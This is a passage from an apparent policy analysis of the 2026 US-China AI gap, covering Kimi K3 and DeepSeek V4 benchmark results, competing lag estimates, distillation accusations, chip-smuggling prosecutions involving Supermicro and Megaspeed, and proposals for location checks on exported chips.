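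Outside analysts still think the shortage is real. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". DeepSeek released versions of its main software tools for Huawei's chips in September 2026, and Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. Rewriting so much software for another company's processors takes skilled engineers away from other research. A laboratory that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have much less reason to do this.

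## Kimi K3 and the dispute over how long the lead is

On 16 July 2026, three months after DeepSeek previewed V4, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and seemed to have fully caught up with the Americans. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it by far the largest open-weight model, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* cited it as proof that the US no longer had a commanding lead.

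Axios relied mainly on Arena, a site that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). In Arena's general text ranking, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

Moonshot published K3's scores on 35 tests. By scaling01's count, K3 did better than Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Those models had come out 49, 7 and 37 days before K3, respectively. If the 35 tests were a fair sample of what models can do, China's lag was down to a few weeks.

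The 35 tests were an unfair sample, since 12 tested vision, another 12 tested agents, and none covered cyberattacks, long documents or pure reasoning. scaling01 also found no serious mathematics test among them. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, its own hard mathematics test, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot claimed less for K3 than Axios did. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the company's statement that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark also found K3 brittle, which made him suspect that Moonshot had tuned it to common tests.

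### The joint test of K3's hacking skills

A week after the announcement, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers two tasks. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets towards a working attack, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

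K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on 20 on average. Given so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, still far below the American models' 49%.

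The second task simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would still produce a split as lopsided as one against six about 6% of the time. The average number of steps is better evidence of a gap than the count of completed attacks.

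UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, so K3's one success shows a danger only to small, weakly protected systems. The two institutes warn that their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models, because it is based only on ExploitBench.

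This test contradicts the claim that K3 had erased the lead, but it covers only one field. K3 was close to the frontier in coding, and it matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently.

### Estimates of the gap

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap. An American model has always led its index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The four-month average gap for open-weight models since January 2026 comes from the same index and equals eight points. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is nearly a US-China comparison, but over a much shorter period.

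In CAISI (2026), the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the lag is about eight months. CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model answers correctly depends on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty:

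odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given question were therefore about 14 times V4's. CAISI judged V4 similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own scores gave a very different result. CAISI read them as showing that V4 matched models released about two months earlier. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months in reasoning, which falls between those two results.

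The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. V4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older, in all three mathematics contests and on one of the two science tests. It did much worse at cyberattacks, at abstract reasoning and on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and cyberattacks and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so those two tests determine 40% of the result. CAISI estimated V4's score on one of them from a subset of the questions. The lag would be shorter if science and mathematics had more weight.

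Outsiders also can't repeat the private tests, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. But private tests are the best protection against inflated scores, because a developer can't train its model on questions it has never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lead for an even mix of the five fields, though not for each of them.

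Clark reports UK AISI's finding that the best open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier at cyberattacks, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and V4 fell between models from August and November 2025. Both did worse in the 32-step network attack, which requires a model to combine many skills. GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older on that test.

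Using early test results, scaling01 estimated K3's score on Epoch AI's index at 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. American models had passed that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Lines fitted to each country's best models give a gap of 6.1 months. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, which are K3's strengths.

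Other estimates measure the lead as a difference in scores rather than in months. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6% difference in June, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state, put it at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

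| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models on an index of many tests | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the same index | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's scores, as read by CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on tests DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
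| UK AISI, as reported by Clark | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 at cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Stanford | 2026 | Scores of the best models | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Scores of the best models | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Scores of the best models | About 3% |

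### Why percentages and months disagree

The gap between two models' test scores depends heavily on how hard the questions are. CAISI's formula, applied to its ability scores for V4 and GPT-5.5, gives each model's expected score on questions of different difficulty.

| Difficulty of the questions | DeepSeek V4 (ability 800) | GPT-5.5 (ability 1,260) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (very easy) | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 |
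| 500 | 84.9% | 98.8% | 13.9 |
| 1,030 | 21.0% | 79.0% | 58.0 |
| 1,800 (very hard) | 0.3% | 4.3% | 4.0 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row. CAISI's actual results show the same pattern, with V4 three points behind GPT-5.5 in one mathematics contest and 34 points behind on PortBench. As models improve, any fixed test becomes easy for all of them, so the gap in scores shrinks even when the follower stays the same number of months behind. An average over several old tests will therefore show China catching up even if it is not.

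Percentages are no better on an index without a maximum. On Epoch AI's index, where the zero is arbitrary, scaling01 gives Fable 5 a score of 160, so K3's 155.5 is 2.8% lower. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.7% without any change in the models.

As described in the first section, a weakness of measuring the lag in months is that the lag shrinks when the frontier speeds up. It can shrink even while the follower falls further behind in ability. A gap of eight points is a lag of 6.9 months when the frontier rises 14 points a year, but a gap of 12 points is a lag of only 5.1 months when the frontier rises 28 points a year.

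Uneven progress also makes single measurements of the lag vary sharply. GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. Thirteen days later Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, less than two points higher. The first American model above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the lag fell to five months. The American frontier had hardly improved between August and November, so a tiny gain was enough to shorten the measured lag by three months. Both figures are longer than Epoch AI's average of four months for open-weight models in 2026, so the measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when two models match.

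All of these measures leave out models that nobody outside the laboratory can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company gave it to selected partners. scaling01 estimates the model's score at 161, well above K3's. He suspects that American laboratories were holding back their best models in July, partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing them, and that K3 would have looked much less impressive next to those models. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, but they have less compute to train them. They also do less safety testing, so they can release models sooner, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of the American lead.

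Training a model for particular tests makes the gap look smaller, whether it is measured in percentages or months. American laboratories do this too, but it probably raises followers' scores more, because followers can see which tests made the leader's last model famous.

### From July to December 2026

K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released better models in those two months.

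The best American models then improved further. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch AI gave it a score of 174, 18.5 points above the estimate for K3, and reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. In July, K3 and Fable 5 had been 4.5 points apart.

Chinese companies have released newer models as well. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times that size. But the company's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has missed its November target. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed insiders, says the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Moonshot loses all access to computing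 power abroad, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027.

China's exact lag in December is unknown. An American model first passed K3's estimated score in February 2026, so if no later Chinese model has beaten K3, China is now ten months behind. If GLM-5.4 or Qwen3.8-Max is better than K3, the lag is shorter. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the lag could reach nine months.

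A forward-looking estimate gives a longer lead. scaling01 calculates that Moonshot's models have gained 13.8 points a year on Epoch AI's index. At that pace, Moonshot would advance from K3 to Fable 5.2's level in November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2 came out. At Z.ai's faster pace of 16.2 points a year, it would get there in September 2027. These dates would put the lead near the bottom of Anthropic's 12 to 24 month range. They assume that Chinese progress will not speed up as American progress has, and each pace is based on a handful of models.

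In July, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and March 2027. Late December now looks unlikely. If GLM-5.5 is the first Chinese model to do so and comes out in the first quarter of 2027, China will have taken nine to twelve months to match Mythos Preview.

### Whether the lag has changed since 2022

China's lag behind the US has shown no steady trend. In Epoch AI's record, which starts in 2023, after the first controls, it has ranged from four to 14 months. Most estimates show it shrinking from late 2025 to July 2026. In cyberattack capability, it fell from as much as ten months to as little as four, and K3's lag was near the bottom of the historical range. The lag has probably grown since. Overall, China has been about six months to a year behind for most of the period, and was briefly closer in mid-2026.

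This history can't show what the export controls did, because we don't know how far behind China would have been without them, and several other things changed at the same time. Suppose the controls doubled the compute ratio while distillation let Chinese laboratories reach the same level with a third of the compute. At the growth rates used in the first section (compute up fourfold a year, algorithms threefold), the controls would add 3.3 months to the lag and distillation would remove 5.3. The lag would shrink by two months even though the controls were working.

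K3 is also a poor test of the controls because it may have been built with American chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive for K3's development. If so, K3 shows what a Chinese laboratory can do with American chips, and is little evidence of whether one could have built it without them. Critics can fairly answer that controls that let a Chinese laboratory use those chips have failed in practice, but that failure would lie in how far the rules reach.

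### What distillation transfers

Export controls on chips do nothing about distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's answers. In the original form of the technique, the smaller model copies the probabilities that the larger one assigns to every possible next token, which carry far more information than the token it finally picks. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text. Training then minimises

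loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the stronger model's answer, and p is the probability that the model in training gives to that token. The loss falls as the new model becomes more likely to write what the stronger one wrote. A developer can also use the stronger model as a judge that scores the new model's own attempts, and scaling01 counts this as a form of distillation.

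A model that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to find a good solution to a difficult problem. With distillation, the follower's model can learn directly from a better model's worked solution. Distillation therefore works well for passing on habits of reasoning, ways of using tools and the ability to do common coding tasks.

Distillation does not replace pretraining. In September 2026, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 230 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 64 times as many. Moonshot would still have needed a lot of chips both to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and to serve it to users.

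Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of how much compute distillation and other shortcuts save. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-5, the first American model to reach K2.5's score, took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as many, although Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative. By the lag formula, an 11-fold gap in compute should produce a lag of nearly 12 months, but K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. The shorter lag implies that shortcuts reduced the compute Moonshot needed by a factor of 3.5. That is an upper limit for distillation, because it includes savings from Moonshot's own methods and from published research.

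Distillation also fails to transfer skills that are missing from the stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this explains K3's poor results at hacking. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of them, and a model trained on those answers could be strong at ordinary coding without learning to attack. This is plausible, but K3's scores are weak evidence for it. UK AISI found other Chinese models only four to seven months behind at hacking, about the same as in other fields. Moonshot may have put less effort into a skill that few customers pay for.

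A follower that depends on distillation also can't easily overtake the leader. It has to wait for the stronger model to become available, then gather its answers, train on them and release the result. By then the leader may have a better model. Distillation can make the lag short but is unlikely to eliminate it unless the follower also has methods of its own.

### The accusations and the response

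Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July 2026 of large-scale distillation of Fable 5 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios gave no evidence that K3 had been trained on Fable 5's answers, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had had time to do this. Fable 5 was 37 days old when Moonshot announced K3. That is probably too short to pretrain such a large model but long enough for some of the training that follows.

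Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the White House's account. Nvidia has an interest in the dispute because evidence that Chinese laboratories use restricted chips supports the case for tighter rules on its sales.

The laboratories' accusations were more detailed. Anthropic gave a count of exchanges, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, the steps a model works through before it answers. American companies have also accused Z.ai of distillation. Only the laboratories can see the records behind these claims, and they compete with the companies they accuse. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much they improved K3. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately responded to Reuters' questions in November.

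The US government first responded by threatening sanctions. TechNews' *控中國竊取 AI 模型，貝森特：美擬調查且可能制裁* (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the government would investigate whether Chinese models had been distilled from American ones. Sanctions would punish a company after it had copied a model, and could not take back weights it had already published.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy, which seems to have had some effect. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the new safeguards had slowed its work, and another source partly blamed them for the delay to GLM-5.5. That delay is better evidence than the forecasts about 2027, because most of it came before new US limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November. But the evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and a three-trillion-parameter model can be delayed for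 many reasons.

The safeguards also protect only the companies that use them. According to Constantin, Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead, and Constantin's source found those companies' latest releases attractive substitutes. In April 2026 Google's best model scored about three points below OpenAI's best on Epoch AI's index, and Meta's about four points below. At 14 points a year, that gap is two to four months. A follower that has to copy the second-best or third-best American laboratory loses about that much time, and it would lose much more if all the American laboratories protected their models equally well.

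## Smuggled chips and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Chinese companies still need chips even if they learn from American models. They get some of them from smugglers, who send restricted chips to China without a US licence, usually inside complete servers and through other Asian countries. A typical AI server holds eight Nvidia chips. Renting chips that stay abroad isn't smuggling, and much of it was legal until November 2026.

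In a joint statement that month, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. One of the smaller cases, described in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, concerns three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from one Californian company, while the case against a co-founder of Supermicro involves billions of dollars.

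### The Supermicro prosecution

Supermicro (Super Micro Computer) is a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor.

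Prosecutors allege that the three men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for itself, when the real customers were in China. They also allege that the men deceived Supermicro's compliance staff and US inspectors. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

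That well-known figure is the value of the purchases, and the department gives no total for what reached China. It gives a specific figure only for servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, which it says were worth at least $510 million. No court has yet ruled on either number.

Each defendant was originally charged with three conspiracies: to violate export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. Sun at first pleaded not guilty, but on 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not establish that Liaw is guilty.

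Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty*. The court moved the start of his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had ordered Supermicro to hand over documents. The lawyer said these could help the defence, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

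Supermicro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said the alleged conduct broke its rules. It put the two employees on leave and cut ties with Sun. In August it announced that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the company gave few details. A 2024 internal review of 11 export transactions had also found no sign of diversion. If the indictment is right, the scheme was already running then.

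In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors brought a smaller case of their own, charging nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro, over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China and another 56 never left Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). They call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" in releasing the chips. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations, and Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

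With eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 B300s, which have the same total processing performance (TPP) as about 2,100 H100s. That is far too few to affect the balance of computing power between the US and China, though DeepSeek used about that many chips to train V3.

### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation

Much less is certain about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to company filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). American officials suspect that it helped China get restricted Nvidia chips. Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it exported any to China, and it has hired a US law firm to count its chips. As of 11 November 2026, there were no reports of charges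 against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement gives these dates but not the investigators' findings.

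Singapore's police and customs service had begun their own investigation in February 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared.

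A year later the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over those declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They issued her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. Neither government has announced a finding that Megaspeed's chips reached China.

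The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had helped Chinese companies get around US export controls. Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and board member on 12 November 2026, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO following reports of two extramarital affairs* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. A few days earlier, President Trump had said that the FBI was investigating. China denied trying to ensnare Huang, and Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" the affair had compromised national security or company secrets.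 Singapore's ministry says its police never investigated Alice Huang for espionage.

The resignation matters to export policy because Jensen Huang was the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls and had personally lobbied Trump to loosen them. It is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips.

### How many chips reach China

Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that investigators detect. The best-known estimate of the whole trade is in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They used public evidence, including press reports of individual deals, and had to guess how much smuggling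 those reports missed.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. It put the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips at about $490,000, roughly 50% above the American price. At that price, $1 billion buys about 16,000 chips. That rate would amount to about 65,000 chips a year, but those three months followed a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip and may have been unusually busy.

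The Supermicro indictment provides a rough check on the CNAS estimate. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, $2.5 billion buys 40,000 to 67,000 chips. The $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks would contain 8,000 to 14,000 chips. If the allegations are true, one group moved about as many chips in those weeks as the low end of the CNAS range for all smuggling in 2024. The median therefore looks more believable than the low end, at least for 2025.

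### The effect on the lead

Suppose the United States would have 11 times China's compute without smuggling, the ratio Anthropic cites for a world of tighter controls. If smuggling increases China's compute by 50%, the ratio falls to 11 / 1.5, or about 7.3. At the first section's growth rates (c = 4, a = 3), the lag falls from 11.6 months to 9.6.

| Smuggled compute, as a share of China's other compute | Compute ratio | Lag |
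|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11.6 months |
| 10% | 10 | 11.1 months |
| 25% | 8.8 | 10.5 months |
| 50% | 7.3 | 9.6 months |
| 100% | 5.5 | 8.2 months |

The 50% case assumes more smuggling than the CNAS median suggests. Based on the counts in the section on the October 2022 rule, China had the equivalent of 1.3 million to 3 million H100s at the end of 2025, depending mostly on how many chips Huawei made. Adding 50% to that would take 640,000 to 1.5 million smuggled H100s. Two years of smuggling at the CNAS median of 140,000 chips a year comes to 280,000. If those were all H100s, they would add between 9% and 22% to China's stock and shorten the lag by 0.4 to 1 month.

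This calculation changes a lot if the chips are newer. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so 280,000 B200s would be equivalent to about 640,000 H100s, enough for the 50% case at the low estimate of China's stock. But most chips smuggled in 2024 must have been older models, because Nvidia had only begun to ship Blackwell chips such as the B200.

The national average may understate the harm from smuggling, because smugglers' best customers are probably the few laboratories near the frontier. Suppose China has 100 units of legal compute, its best laboratory has 10 of them, and smugglers bring in another 50. If that laboratory gets 20 of the smuggled units, its compute triples and it moves 5.3 months closer to the American leader, while the national lag shrinks by only two months.

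Training a leading model doesn't require a large share of the smuggled chips. Unemployment Labs estimated that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells to train V4-Pro. At the server prices above, 2,500 Blackwells cost about $90 million to $160 million, or roughly 4% to 6% of the purchases in the Supermicro case.

Other considerations suggest that the 9.6-month figure overstates the harm. At a 50% markup, a fixed budget buys a third fewer chips, and money spent on smuggled chips can't be spent on Huawei's. Small batches of chips in different cities are also hard to combine for one training run. Nvidia argues that building data centres from smuggled products is a losing proposition because Nvidia services only authorised ones. If these problems halved the value of the smuggled chips in the 50% case, the chips would shorten the lag by about 1.1 months instead of two.

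These problems probably matter less to a large laboratory with good engineers than to an ordinary buyer. If the American official quoted earlier was right that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, the company gathered enough of them in one place and kept them running. The concentration of chips in a few laboratories therefore seems to matter more to the race at the frontier than the chips' cost or lack of support.

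### More money and staff for BIS

BIS has few resources for the amount of trade it polices. Its entire budget in fiscal 2025 was about $191 million, less than 8% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, though Congress has since increased it. As recently as 2025, a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Better enforcement seems likely to cost little relative to what it could achieve. In the 50% example, stopping half the smuggling would raise the compute ratio from 7.3 to 8.8 and lengthen the lead by 0.9 months. American companies would need 20% more compute to get the same result by building data centres.

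One objection is that prosecutions come too late. The servers in the Supermicro case had allegedly been in China for months before anyone faced charges, and the Megaspeed investigation has run for about two years without charges. Punishment may still deter others. The joint statement reports that monetary penalties have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration, but that figure covers all export control cases. Staff who can stop a shipment before it leaves would do more good than punishment, as the 56 servers still in Taiwan suggest.

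American officers also depend on governments with different laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors use fraud law. In a case separate from Megaspeed's, a fifth person, a company director, faces 41 charges over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

Cooperation has been poor in both directions. Singapore's ministry says it learned of American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the BIS visit, and that Supermicro gave Singapore's police limited cooperation. The ministry has asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help with Supermicro several times since September 2025 and has received little. More staff in Washington would fix that only if some of them were assigned to answer such requests.

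Informants could partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would pay people who report violations a share of the resulting fines. Rewards might tempt some people to make false accusations, which BIS would then need staff to check.

### Location checks built into chips

Inspectors visit a warehouse once and can be misled about what is in it. A location check would let the seller or the government test where a chip is at any time. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

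d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, while a chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer in a few milliseconds.

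A slow reply is harder to interpret, since a slow network may be the only cause, so the check needs trusted servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be. It also relies on the secret key staying secret, and it can't locate a chip that never replies. BIS could still use missing replies to decide which buyers to visit first, which is valuable for an agency with so few officers.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department six months to require location verification on restricted chips before export, and sellers would have to report chips found in the wrong place. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

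Nvidia opposes compulsory controls in its hardware. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that any built-in means of outside control gives hackers and hostile governments something to attack. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that let officials decode encrypted phone calls and turned out to have security flaws. He also warned that such features would destroy trust in American technology.

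The security argument is strong against a kill switch, which would let someone disable thousands of chips remotely. It is weaker against a check that only measures distance, because an attacker who broke it would learn roughly where a chip was but could not turn it off. Nvidia can reasonably fear that one requirement would lead to others, since the bill also requires the government to study further security mechanisms.

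Some evidence supports the argument about trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. But China's suspicions are a weak reason to leave the checks out of chips that Chinese companies may not buy anyway. The commercial risk is that customers in Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia would object too, and perhaps buy Chinese chips once those are good enough.

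In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, which weakens any claim that location checks are impractical. Installing the software is optional, and a buyer who plans to send the chips to China presumably would not install it. Compulsory checks would solve this problem for new chips but do less about the hundreds of thousands that may already be in China.

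Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass the check even if a laboratory in Beijing were using it over the internet to train a model.

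## Rented chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a laboratory in Beijing could legally train a model on Nvidia's best chips if the chips stayed abroad and belonged to someone else. Export controls covered selling and shipping chips but not remote access, which means using chips in a data centre over a network.

The gap predates the chip controls. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A laboratory that trains a model this way leases a block of servers, uploads its code and data, and downloads the finished parameters weeks later. The heaviest traffic is between chips inside the data centre, so the distance to China makes little difference.

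### Who rents, and how much

By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their newest language models in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). They typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. The practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict sales of the H20. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China. Chinese companies can't move private data abroad, so when they customise a model with a local client's data, they have to do it in China.

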